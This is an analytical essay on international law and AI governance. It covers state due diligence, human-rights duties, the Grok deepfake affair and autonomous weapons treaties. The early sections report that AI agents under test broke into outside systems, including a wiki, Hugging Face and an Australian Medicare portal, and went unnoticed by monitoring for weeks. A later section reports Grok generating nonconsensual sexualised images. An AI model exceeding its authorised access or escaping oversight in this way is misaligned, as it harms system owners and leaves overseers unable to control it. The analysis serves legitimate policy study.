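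Anthropic said in July that its agents had compromised systems at at least three organisations, which it did not name. OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki earlier in the year. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, and that some employees had known for weeks. OpenAI then said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

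### How the governments and the company responded

Albanese called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to complain about the delay and the manner of the notice, and promised "legal consequences". OpenAI apologised on 28 September. It said it had cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned, and that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee on 6 October, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

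Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then examined the affair in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. It called the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate" and recommended that the government consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, but the review itself created no reporting duty, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes. The government also plans an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

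Australia directed all of this at the company. Neither government appears to have publicly treated the intrusion as a matter between states. The known American response to the wider run of incidents came through criminal law enforcement, with the FBI becoming involved after the Hugging Face attack. Australia's restraint towards a close ally is understandable, but it means no one has tested how due diligence applies to these facts.

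### Did the United States meet the duty?

Suppose Australia had made the claim. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so the United States had authority over the company wherever the servers were.

Australia would struggle to show serious harm. An agent read some non-public files on a statistics site and left some files behind, and investigators had found no wider compromise when Albanese spoke. In the Bosnian case the Court held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually occurs. By analogy, Australia could not establish a breach if it had only narrowly avoided serious harm. Environmental law can be stricter. In 2015 the Court found that Costa Rica had broken the law by building a road beside a shared river without first assessing the risk, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. Australia could similarly argue that a powerful agent with internet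 access and without the usual safeguards created a serious risk, whatever it actually did, but a court would have to extend a rule about rivers to software.

There is no public evidence that any American official knew about this agent on 18 June. It is easier to argue that the United States had constructive knowledge, meaning that it should have known, because specialists were familiar with the danger well before the summer. Vinh Nguyen, an AI fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, said after the Hugging Face attack that people in the field had anticipated such an event (Hendrix, 2026, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*). By 11 August, a month before Services Australia received OpenAI's email, Australia's signals agency had warned online services that AI agents might find and exploit weaknesses "at speed and scale" (ASD, 2026).

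A state may know that agents can escape without knowing that one has. In *Corfu Channel* the judges could infer Albania's knowledge because its lookouts could see the water. No American agency had a comparable view of OpenAI's internal tests. Only the company knew what it had asked the agent to do, which safeguards it had left off, and what its staff had warned about. According to press reports that Stone cites, employees had complained about the monitoring of tests months before the Hugging Face attack. From 11 August until it sent the email, only OpenAI could have connected the visit to the portal with one of its models, unless it had privately told someone else.

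Outsiders had some ways to detect such activity. The portal's operator could in principle have noticed strange files on its server. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found traces of agent swarms probing the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and two American sites in May and June, and linked the swarms to OpenAI. Such traces can show that an automated system probed a site, but they seldom show why or who authorised it.

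After 16 July the American position becomes harder to defend. Once OpenAI had admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a diligent government had reason to ask what else they had done and whether anyone abroad needed a warning. OpenAI looked into the first question itself and had an answer by mid-August. Nobody has established publicly whether American officials also asked it, or whether they learned of the Australian entry before Australia did. If they knew and said nothing for weeks, their silence would begin to resemble Albania's silence about the mines.

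The United States had capacity in the broad sense. It has courts, investigators and the power to legislate, and Hendrix mentions export-control directives that had recently restricted two Anthropic models. But it could not have stopped this intrusion while it was happening, because nobody had told it that the test was running.

The test is least settled on what a reasonable government would have done beforehand. American law already punished computer intrusion, but criminal law works poorly against an act that no person intended. California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. As enacted, it counts the loss of control of a model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, so the Medicare entry would very probably not have qualified. In the climate opinion, the Court used international standards to help decide what diligence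 requires. There were hardly any such standards for AI incidents, as OpenAI itself had observed.

To obtain compensation, Australia would have to prove causation as well as a breach. Marques separates factual causation (whether the harm would have happened without the conduct) from legal causation (whether the link was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility). Factual causation can be hard to establish when the conduct is a failure to act. Albania owed full compensation because a warning would have kept the destroyers out of the minefield. But Serbia owed none for failing to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, because the Court could not be sufficiently certain that action by Serbia would have averted it. American action after Hugging Face could not have prevented an entry that had happened a month earlier. It might have shortened the delay in telling Australia, but it is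 unclear what loss that delay caused. Nobody could tell Stone, when he asked, how much staff time and outside help the investigation had taken.

On the facts now public, the United States probably did not breach the duty on 18 June. There is a reasonable argument that it breached it afterwards, but that argument depends either on a duty to make inquiries, which it has never accepted for cyberspace, or on evidence that American officials knew and kept quiet. A claim against the company would avoid these problems but face others. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps remain in the liability of model developers.

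### What better rules would have changed

By Stone's count, Australia waited 84 days to be notified. For the first 54 days, OpenAI had not noticed what its agent had done. No reporting rule could have helped during that time, because a company cannot report what it has not found. Better internal monitoring could have helped, as could an outside inspector who had access to the tests and the power to enforce it.

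The other 30 days were a failure of notification. OpenAI knew, but apparently no law obliged it to tell Australia by a fixed date. It says it wanted to finish investigating first. If a law had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, Services Australia would have heard in mid-August. This would be a new national law and would not need a treaty. Australia was responsible for the nine-day delay after the email. PM&C found that the government had designed its incident procedures for malicious attacks and that they did not suit this kind of event.

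A settled international duty of due diligence would have given Australia grounds to ask the United States what it knew about the intrusion and what it required of its laboratories. It might also have given the United States a reason to acquire the access it needed to answer. The duty alone would not have revealed the intrusion sooner.

PM&C recommends that the government keep encouraging AI companies to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, to gain leverage over them. This could leave Australia facing such a claim itself. If an agent being tested in Sydney got into a ministry's server in Jakarta, Indonesia could ask Australia what it had known and what it had done to find out.

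## What do human-rights rules require, and whom do they bind?

Human-rights law protects people, mainly from their own governments, whereas the UN Charter and the rules on sovereignty protect states from one another. Human-rights law therefore covers many uses of AI that never cross a border.

Two treaties from 1966 contain the core human-rights rules. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers privacy, free expression and freedom from torture, among other rights. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers health, work and education. More than 170 states have joined each, but of the two leading AI powers, the United States has ratified only the civil and political Covenant, and China only the economic and social one.

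### The duties to respect and to protect

A state must respect human rights, so its own officials may not violate them. A police force that scans faces unlawfully breaches this duty. The state must also protect rights by taking reasonable steps against violations by private people and companies. It fails to do so if it has no law against letting software reject tenants by ethnicity. States may realise economic and social rights gradually, as their resources allow, but the ban on discrimination applies at once.

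The duty to protect can extend to harm done online. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone had posted a dating advertisement in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law gave the police no way to make the internet provider identify the customer. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate European treaty with similar rights, held that Finland had violated the boy's right to privacy, although the culprit had no connection to the state.

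### When a state may limit a right

A state may limit most rights if it meets four conditions. A law must authorise the limit and be precise enough for people to foresee how officials will use it (legality). The limit must serve a purpose that the treaty allows, such as public safety (legitimate aim). It must be the mildest measure that would achieve that purpose (necessity), and its benefit must justify the harm to the person affected (proportionality).

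The European Court applied these conditions to AI surveillance in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist. Police found pictures of him on Telegram. The European Court accepted that the police had used facial recognition to identify him, and then to find and arrest him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a demonstration.

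The judges strongly doubted that Russian law met the first condition, because its very broad terms let police process biometric data with few safeguards. They accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate aim. Russia lost on necessity and proportionality because police had used a highly intrusive technology against a peaceful protester who had committed a minor offence and endangered nobody. If police had been looking for someone who had planted a bomb, the judges might well have decided those two points differently, but their doubts about the law would have remained.

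The judgment had little effect in Moscow. The year before, Russia had ceased to be a member of the Council of Europe, the human-rights organisation to which the court belongs, and Russia no longer carries out the court's new judgments.

### Asylum decisions and generated content

Some rights cannot be weighed against a state's other interests. For example, a state may not send anyone to a country where they face a real risk of torture. European authorities use AI in asylum systems to check identities, assess credibility and detect lies. Oweke warns in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* that opaque decisions in these systems could return people to persecution, but he cites no particular case. If this happened, the government could not defend the return by showing that the software was usually right.

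Human-rights rules also prohibit discrimination. If a lie detector misjudges applicants from one country more often than other applicants, the state needs a reasonable and objective justification for the difference, and a faulty tool does not provide one. But applicants seldom see the error rates. A committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) has warned that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge". The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to provide an effective remedy, but that right is of little use to applicants who can't find out why they were rejected.

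The Covenant's distinction between opinion and expression matters for AI-generated content. Nobody may ever interfere with a person's right to hold an opinion, but a state may restrict expression if the restriction passes the limitation test. An order that chatbots refuse to criticise the president would fail that test, because shielding a politician from criticism is not a legitimate aim. It is less clear when AI-generated persuasion interferes with opinion. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, says that states may not coerce people into holding an opinion but, as with the rule on non-intervention, it is uncertain when persuasion becomes coercion.

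### Companies and people abroad

Like most treaties, the Covenants do not directly bind companies. The law professor Mark Chinen calls this a major weakness of the system in a podcast interview, *Mark Chinen on International Human Rights Law* (Frazier, Chinen and Patja, 2024).

The main international standard for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these non-binding principles, every company should respect human rights, look for and reduce the harm its business does to them, and help put right any harm it causes. The search for harm is called "human-rights due diligence", and is different from the duty of due diligence that states owe each other. The European Union made part of the Principles compulsory for large companies in a 2024 directive, but later postponed the directive's application.

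Chinen's interviewer suggested that AI companies may favour international rules because they expect those rules to be weaker than national ones. Chinen, who had no inside knowledge, thought this might be part of the companies' strategy. If so, a company's support for human-rights principles is little evidence of whether it would accept a regulator with the power to enforce them.

A state's duties to people abroad depend on what "jurisdiction" means. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state owes its duties to people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States reads this as requiring both conditions. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice held that the Covenant also covers what a state does abroad when it exercises jurisdiction there. This test is easier to apply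 to prisons and occupied land than to data, because a state can read a foreigner's messages without controlling the person or the place where they live.

In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court held that surveillance of two men living outside the United Kingdom fell within British jurisdiction because British agencies would have searched their data inside the country. Lawyers could make the same argument about a model that profiles foreigners abroad from a domestic data centre. The argument is harder to make about private companies. The commentary to the Guiding Principles says that human-rights law does not generally require or forbid states to regulate what their companies do abroad.

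### The Grok deepfake affair

In December 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would "undress" people in uploaded photographs. According to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, it produced thousands of sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown, some of whom were children. A study by the research group AI Forensics, reported by Computer Weekly, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of cases, and 81 per cent of those images showed people presenting as women. "Minimal attire" would also include lawful images, such as a swimsuit picture that someone requested of themselves.

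Existing law already covered the worst of this. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy and reputation, so states that had joined it had to give people on their territory reasonable protection. A 2000 protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child requires its parties to criminalise child sexual abuse images made "by whatever means". The United States has ratified that protocol, though not the Convention.

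Authorities responded within days, as Just Security acknowledges, but each had limited reach.

| Authority | What it did | Where its power stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Banned Grok outright | Could not compel anyone to act in other countries |
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Opened a formal investigation into X | Can enforce duties only for people in the UK, and must hear the company before deciding |
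| California's attorney general | Sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter | Needs a court to compel a company that refuses, and can invoke only the law that applies in California |
| European Commission | Ordered X to preserve documents about Grok | Secured evidence but did not stop the images |
| France | Raided X's offices in Paris | Could search only premises in France |
| Brazil's chief prosecutor | Told X to stop the content within five days or face legal action | Still had to take that action if X refused |
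| US senators | Asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores | Could only ask |

By 15 January, X had told Ofcom (2026) that it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Just Security says the restriction applied only where such images are illegal, and concludes that xAI was doing the minimum each country required. Even this limited restriction seems to have worked poorly. InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026) says Reuters found in February that Grok still made such images after users warned that the people shown had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform.

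The British case is the best test of enforcement because Ofcom has strong powers. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make advertisers and payment firms withdraw or internet providers block the site. But according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open on 14 October, nine months after it began, and Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding of a breach. Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. The one concrete change it had obtained was that X closed a gap that had sometimes let accounts with no age check reach pornography.

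British law also has a gap. Ofcom has warned that it can do less about standalone chatbots than about social networks, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. The law firm Katten explains in *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* that the Online Safety Act covers AI images that users share with each other. It does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its user, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. A chatbot that makes sexual deepfakes can generate pornography, so the Act does apply to it. But the Act's duties on pornography providers are meant to keep children from seeing the material, and they do little to protect the women it depicts.

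### Would new rules have changed the outcome?

A new right would have made little difference, because the victims already had a right to privacy and no government argued that they should have to put up with the images. But they had no one to make xAI change the model for every user. The United States was best placed to do that, but it interprets the Covenant as creating no obligations to victims abroad, such as a woman in Jakarta.

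A new duty on developers looks more promising because it could apply when the model makes an image, before anyone shares it. The EU has since created such a duty by banning "nudification" tools. In January, 57 members of the European Parliament called for the ban, and the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* that it took effect in December 2026. The ban is new law, though not a new treaty, and it binds companies only in the EU market. On its own, it would not prevent xAI from continuing its country-by-country approach. A similar duty in American law would be harder to avoid.

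Just Security proposes that national AI safety institutes share data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI harm crosses borders, and that governments sign agreements obliging each other's regulators to respond. Faster data sharing would have helped little in the Grok affair, because the images were on a public social network and authorities knew about them almost at once. A shared obligation to respond might have helped more, especially if several large markets had demanded the same change to the model. But the proposed agreements would require each regulator to do only what its national law already allows.

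Ofcom needed no foreign government's help to reach a provisional view on X's duties in Britain, but it had not done so by October. This makes it hard to fully accept Just Security's further claim that the affair was a failure of infrastructure rather than political will. Some of the delay comes from valuable procedures that protect companies from unfair decisions, but coordination between regulators cannot make any one of them faster than its own procedures allow.

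### What the Framework Convention on AI adds

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024), which opened for signature in September 2024, is the nearest thing to a human-rights treaty on AI. Parties must ensure that AI systems are used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The most useful part is probably the article on remedies, which requires parties to ensure that information about AI systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented. Where appropriate, the people affected must receive enough of this information to contest a decision, and they must be able to complain to an authority. These rules would help an asylum seeker who cannot find out why their application failed.

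The treaty is weaker on companies than on public bodies. A party must apply it to public bodies and to companies acting for them. For other companies, the party may either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles and Ukraine the other measures, while the EU will rely on its AI Act. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights.

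Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, finds that negotiators lowered the level of protection during drafting, partly by choosing to regulate companies only indirectly. She thinks the treaty still has value, because abstract obligations are not necessarily weak and judges could use its principles to interpret existing human rights. Judges could do this only in courts that already have jurisdiction.

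The treaty was not in force in late 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories in October but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council, so its ratification does not count towards the three. Even if four more signatories ratified in December, the treaty would not take effect until April 2027. The United States has signed but not ratified, and China has not signed. An early study for the Council had proposed a framework convention as one option, partly on the grounds that states would be more willing to join a less detailed treaty.

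Supervision would also be light. Each party would report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference could make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it could not fine anyone. The treaty creates no court and no international body that victims could complain to. National overseers would do most of the enforcement, and each party must make its overseers independent and give them the powers, expertise and resources they need.

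### States that lack the expertise to use existing rights

Many governments could not easily provide such an overseer. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, gives the example of cancer-detection tools that are trained on data from rich countries and misdiagnose patients elsewhere, whose skin tones and disease profiles were missing from the data. Those patients may already have a right to health and a right not to suffer discrimination. But they can enforce either right only if someone notices the errors, tests the tool on local patients and gets records from its maker. If the health ministry has nobody who can do this, the patient's lawyer has little evidence to bring to court, and adding another right to the treaty would not help.

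The argument is good, but a lack of expertise is only part of the problem. Oweke stresses that most governments have limited insight into, and influence over, how these systems are developed. Even a skilled regulator in Nairobi needs the developer's data, and without a statute may have no power to demand it. Pasqua finds in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* that voluntary principles leave the largest enforcement gaps where a country has little or no AI legislation.

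Indonesia responded to the Grok affair faster than Britain did, by blocking the service. Blocking takes little technical skill, but it is a blunt measure. The Human Rights Committee says that restrictions on online expression should target particular content and that general bans on sites or systems are incompatible with the Covenant, which Indonesia has joined. A regulator able to test Grok's image tool could have demanded a narrower fix. A government without that ability has to choose between banning a whole service and leaving its people unprotected.

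The Framework Convention offers poorer states little help with this. It encourages parties to assist other states "as appropriate" but does not oblige them to. Most poorer states cannot join it yet, and no African state has signed. Until it enters into force, only Council of Europe members, the EU and the states that helped draft it may sign. After that, other states can join only if they are invited, and every party must agree to the invitation.

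## Where does existing law run out?

The women whose photographs Grok altered had a right to privacy, but no authority could enforce it everywhere. Critics of the claim that existing rules are enough say that, for other dangers of advanced AI, the rules themselves are inadequate. Sometimes states have never accepted a rule, and sometimes the rule is so broad that nobody can tell whether a state has broken it. Better enforcement helps when a state ignores a clear rule, but it helps less when the rule is vague and not at all when there is no rule.

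### Building a dangerous system

In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice rejected the United States' argument that Nicaragua's military build-up helped justify US support for the Nicaraguan rebels. It held that no rule limits any state's armaments unless that state has accepted the rule, by treaty or otherwise. Ten years later, in its opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court looked for a rule prohibiting the weapons and did not require one permitting them.

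A state therefore breaks no general rule merely by training a model capable of crippling another country's banks. The Charter and the rules on sovereignty apply once the state uses the model or threatens to. Commercial models are not armaments, so the *Nicaragua* passage does not cover them directly. But the principle behind it, that states are free to do what no rule forbids, does cover them, and international courts have generally assumed that principle since the 1920s.

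Treaties on particular weapons restrict development. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing a pathogen as a weapon, whatever software they use. But it covers pathogens, toxins and the equipment for delivering them. A model that could design a pathogen is none of these, so training one probably doesn't breach the Convention if nobody uses it to make a weapon.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict, is the nearest thing to a general rule on development. It requires a state that develops a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The state reviews its own weapon and need not publish the result. It also only has to consider whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully, so a weapon could pass the review and still be dangerous to build.

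Defenders of existing law can reply that a state's duty of due diligence begins before any harm occurs. In 2001 the International Law Commission adopted a separate set of articles on lawful but hazardous activities. Under these articles, the host state should require prior authorisation, assess the risk and notify states that might be harmed. The articles expressly cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm, and some researchers describe the risk of losing control of an AI system in those terms. A government that let a laboratory train such a system without a licence or a risk assessment would fall short of the articles even if no harm followed.

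The reply is good, but it has limits. States have never turned the articles into a treaty, although the basic duties to prevent harm and assess risk are also customary law. The articles cover only harm that results from an activity's physical consequences, so they fit deaths in a blackout better than corrupted bank records. They also regulate dangerous activities without banning them. If a neighbour objects and consultations fail, the host state must take the neighbour's interests into account but may still allow the activity.

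Due diligence could oblige a government to license and inspect its laboratories. It could not easily set common limits on what models may do or how much compute a company may use, because each government would first decide for itself what was reasonable. Banning some systems outright would require a new rule.

### How much testing is enough?

A government that licenses its laboratories might require them to test agents on an isolated network, monitor every test live, or pay outsiders to look for weaknesses. International law does not specify which of these is enough. Two governments could honestly disagree about whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable at the time of the test that ended in Australia's Medicare portal.

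The same difficulty arises in war, where the rules are older and more detailed. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and strikes targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. The ICRC thinks existing law applies regardless of the technology used and already bans any such weapon whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

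The word "sufficiently" is difficult to apply. If each drone in a swarm of ten has a 2 per cent chance of mistaking a civilian vehicle for a tank, and the errors are independent, there is about an 18 per cent chance that at least one will do so. No treaty specifies whether that risk is acceptable.

States disagree about what counts as a single attack. If one weapon makes several strikes, each strike could be an attack, or the whole mission could be. The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. Some states weigh the military advantage of an attack "as a whole", which might let a commander justify a strike whose own military value was too small to outweigh the civilian harm.

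Defenders of existing law reply that broad standards are normal and often useful. A treaty that had fixed its tests in March 2025, when the best models could manage tasks of about an hour, would have been out of date before most parliaments could ratify it. Broad duties can also become more precise without a new treaty. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges states to hold their ships to generally accepted standards on pollution, and the International Maritime Organization updates those standards. Advanced AI has no equivalent standards yet, so for now this solution is only a possibility.

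Due diligence is a vague standard, but some cases are clear. A government that allowed a laboratory to release a powerful hacking agent without any testing would fail it under any plausible interpretation. Disputes are more likely when a company has done some testing and a foreign government thinks it should have done more, and that is where the vagueness matters most.

Figueroa (2025) argues in *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence* that international law places most duties on states and so overlooks the power of large technology companies and the great differences between states in expertise and resources. He thinks the Council of Europe's Framework Convention repeats ideas already agreed on, such as transparency and accountability, without adding new mechanisms for managing AI. Much of this criticism would also apply to a new treaty that left regulation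 to states, so it is a better argument for placing duties directly on companies, or for helping weaker regulators, than for new law in general.

### What a commander must decide before launching

Two rules of the law of armed conflict matter most for autonomous weapons. The principle of distinction allows commanders to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. They may not attack soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, or civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting. The principle of proportionality prohibits them from launching an attack if they should expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

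Both rules require judgements that depend on time and place. A warship is a military objective by nature and usually remains one. A civilian bus becomes a military objective when it carries troops to the front and stops being one when it returns to ordinary service. A person's status can change within seconds. In the ICRC's example, a sensor may detect similar movements when one soldier lays down a rifle to surrender and another raises one to fire.

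An autonomous weapon compares what its sensors detect with a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle. Its user doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when. The ICRC concludes that the commander must therefore assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. This is feasible for a ship's defences against missiles on the open sea, but far harder for a drone searching a town for trucks. A commander who can't make the assessment must not launch the weapon, because that would be like firing without seeing the target.

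On this reading, existing law already covers the most alarming weapons. It forbids an army from releasing a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict, and the army cannot excuse itself by blaming the machine. This reading leaves open whether anyone commits a crime by releasing it.

### A killing that nobody intended

War crimes usually require a guilty state of mind. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and a few other grave offences, generally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Knowing only that it might happen is not usually enough.

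Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that autonomous weapons undermine this requirement. Systems that learn may behave in ways their designers did not foresee. In a swarm, the choice of target can result from many machines interacting. When jamming cuts the link to the pilot, nobody can see what the drone sees, and investigators may be unable to reconstruct it afterwards. He therefore thinks prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills in an unforeseeable way while out of contact.

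Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. It does not solve the problem, because it depends on a subordinate committing a crime. A drone can't commit a crime, and if its human operator lacked the necessary intent, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for.

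Castellanos-Jankiewicz relies on two incidents in Ukraine. The earlier one is the swarm attack on soldiers near Bakhmut in about 2024. Soldiers are lawful targets unless they have surrendered or can no longer fight, and nothing he reports suggests that either was true of these soldiers. There is therefore no known war crime here that went unpunished because a machine chose the target. The drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said of the selected area that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead". An operator who knew that, and knew that civilians were present, would have the required intent because the civilians' deaths would follow in the ordinary course of events.

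The other incident fits Castellanos-Jankiewicz's argument better. In July 2026, a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. According to forensic analysis he cites, the drone had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people taking shelter. He asks who intended those deaths, since the operators had selected "a target category, not a victim".

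The answer depends first on whether the petrol station was a civilian object. It was, unless the Ukrainian army was using it or intended to, or its location gave it military importance. If the operators knew that it was civilian and attacked it anyway, they intended an unlawful attack, regardless of how the drone steered itself. If it was a lawful target, prosecutors would probably have to prove that the operators knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. That would be difficult, as it would be if an ordinary missile had gone off course and hit the same building. The main difference AI made was that nobody who could have called off the attack was watching.

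The gap in criminal law is therefore narrower than Castellanos-Jankiewicz suggests. If a commander tests a weapon properly and it fails in a way nobody could foresee, existing law treats the deaths as an accident, and there are good reasons not to imprison anyone. A commander who suspects that the weapon is unreliable and launches it anyway is more troubling. The International Criminal Court's statute generally does not cover such recklessness, although in *Galić* (2003) the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A new treaty could settle the matter by making it a crime to launch an autonomous weapon without adequate testing.

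A state can be responsible for breaching the rules on distinction without proof that any one soldier had a criminal state of mind, so Ukraine could bring a claim against Russia even if no individual was guilty. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants "enforceable obligations" for states that use unpredictable weapons. Many of these obligations already exist, and the main gap is enforcement.

He also wants the companies that build the weapons to be liable. Here he identifies a rule missing from international law, which places no general duty of that kind on manufacturers. A national court might still hold a company liable under its own law.

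### The November conference on autonomous weapons

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called on governments to negotiate binding rules by 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

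By August 2026, a group of government experts had drafted a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit. The draft also required human judgement and control, and testing in realistic and varied conditions. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but asked for an added ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also asked that the remaining weapons be limited to targeting objects that are military by nature, a restriction that had appeared in earlier drafts.

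These additions show why the ICRC can believe both that existing law applies and that states need a treaty. Much of the draft would spell out existing duties in more detail, but a complete ban on weapons that target people would go further, because existing law judges most weapons by how an army uses them. Laurent Gisel, who leads the ICRC's legal work on the conduct of war, told Gault (2026) in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* that the law applies to the weapons of "tomorrow" as well as today's, and that some autonomous weapons still need specific prohibitions. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that he is not seeking to ban them all.

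Governments brought this disagreement to the Convention's review conference in Geneva, which ran from 16 to 21 November. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia contended that existing law governs autonomous weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most participating governments replied that states had not designed the laws of war for automated targeting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

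The conference works by consensus, so a single objection was enough to stop the majority. The 128 parties gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument", and put off deciding whether it would be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, it still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the other phrase had been removed.

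Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that works on the laws of war, is critical of the result. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called it a "significant step forward". The two views are compatible, given how little the earlier talks had produced. The parties now have a mandate to draft a text, but any of them, including Russia and the United States, can still block a binding version.

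The outcome supports the claim that new rules take years to negotiate. It also presents a difficulty for people who favour enforcement over new law, since a government that says existing law is enough may trust that law or may be content with how rarely anyone enforces it. Neither Russia nor the United States belongs to the International Criminal Court. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the Convention, as states did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but Russia and the United States never joined that ban.

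### Red lines and narrower treaties

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, published in September 2025, extends beyond weapons. Its lead organisers were Niki Iliadis and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, and its signatories include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and 11 former heads of state or ministers. The signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit certain uses and behaviours of AI everywhere, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". They did not endorse a particular list, but the organisers offered examples.

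Some of their examples would mainly strengthen commitments that states have already made. The United States and China have agreed, though not by treaty, that AI should not control the decision to launch nuclear weapons. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted a recommendation in 2021 that rejects AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Figueroa points out that the recommendation is not binding. Many states have long outlawed child sexual abuse images, whatever tool produced them.

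Other bans would fill gaps in existing law. One is a ban on the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. At present, the host state need only take reasonable care, and several governments deny having even that duty in cyberspace. Another is a ban on using AI with superhuman powers of persuasion to manipulate large populations. The current rule on non-intervention covers only coercion, and a foreign influence campaign is unlikely to count as coercion if voters can still choose.

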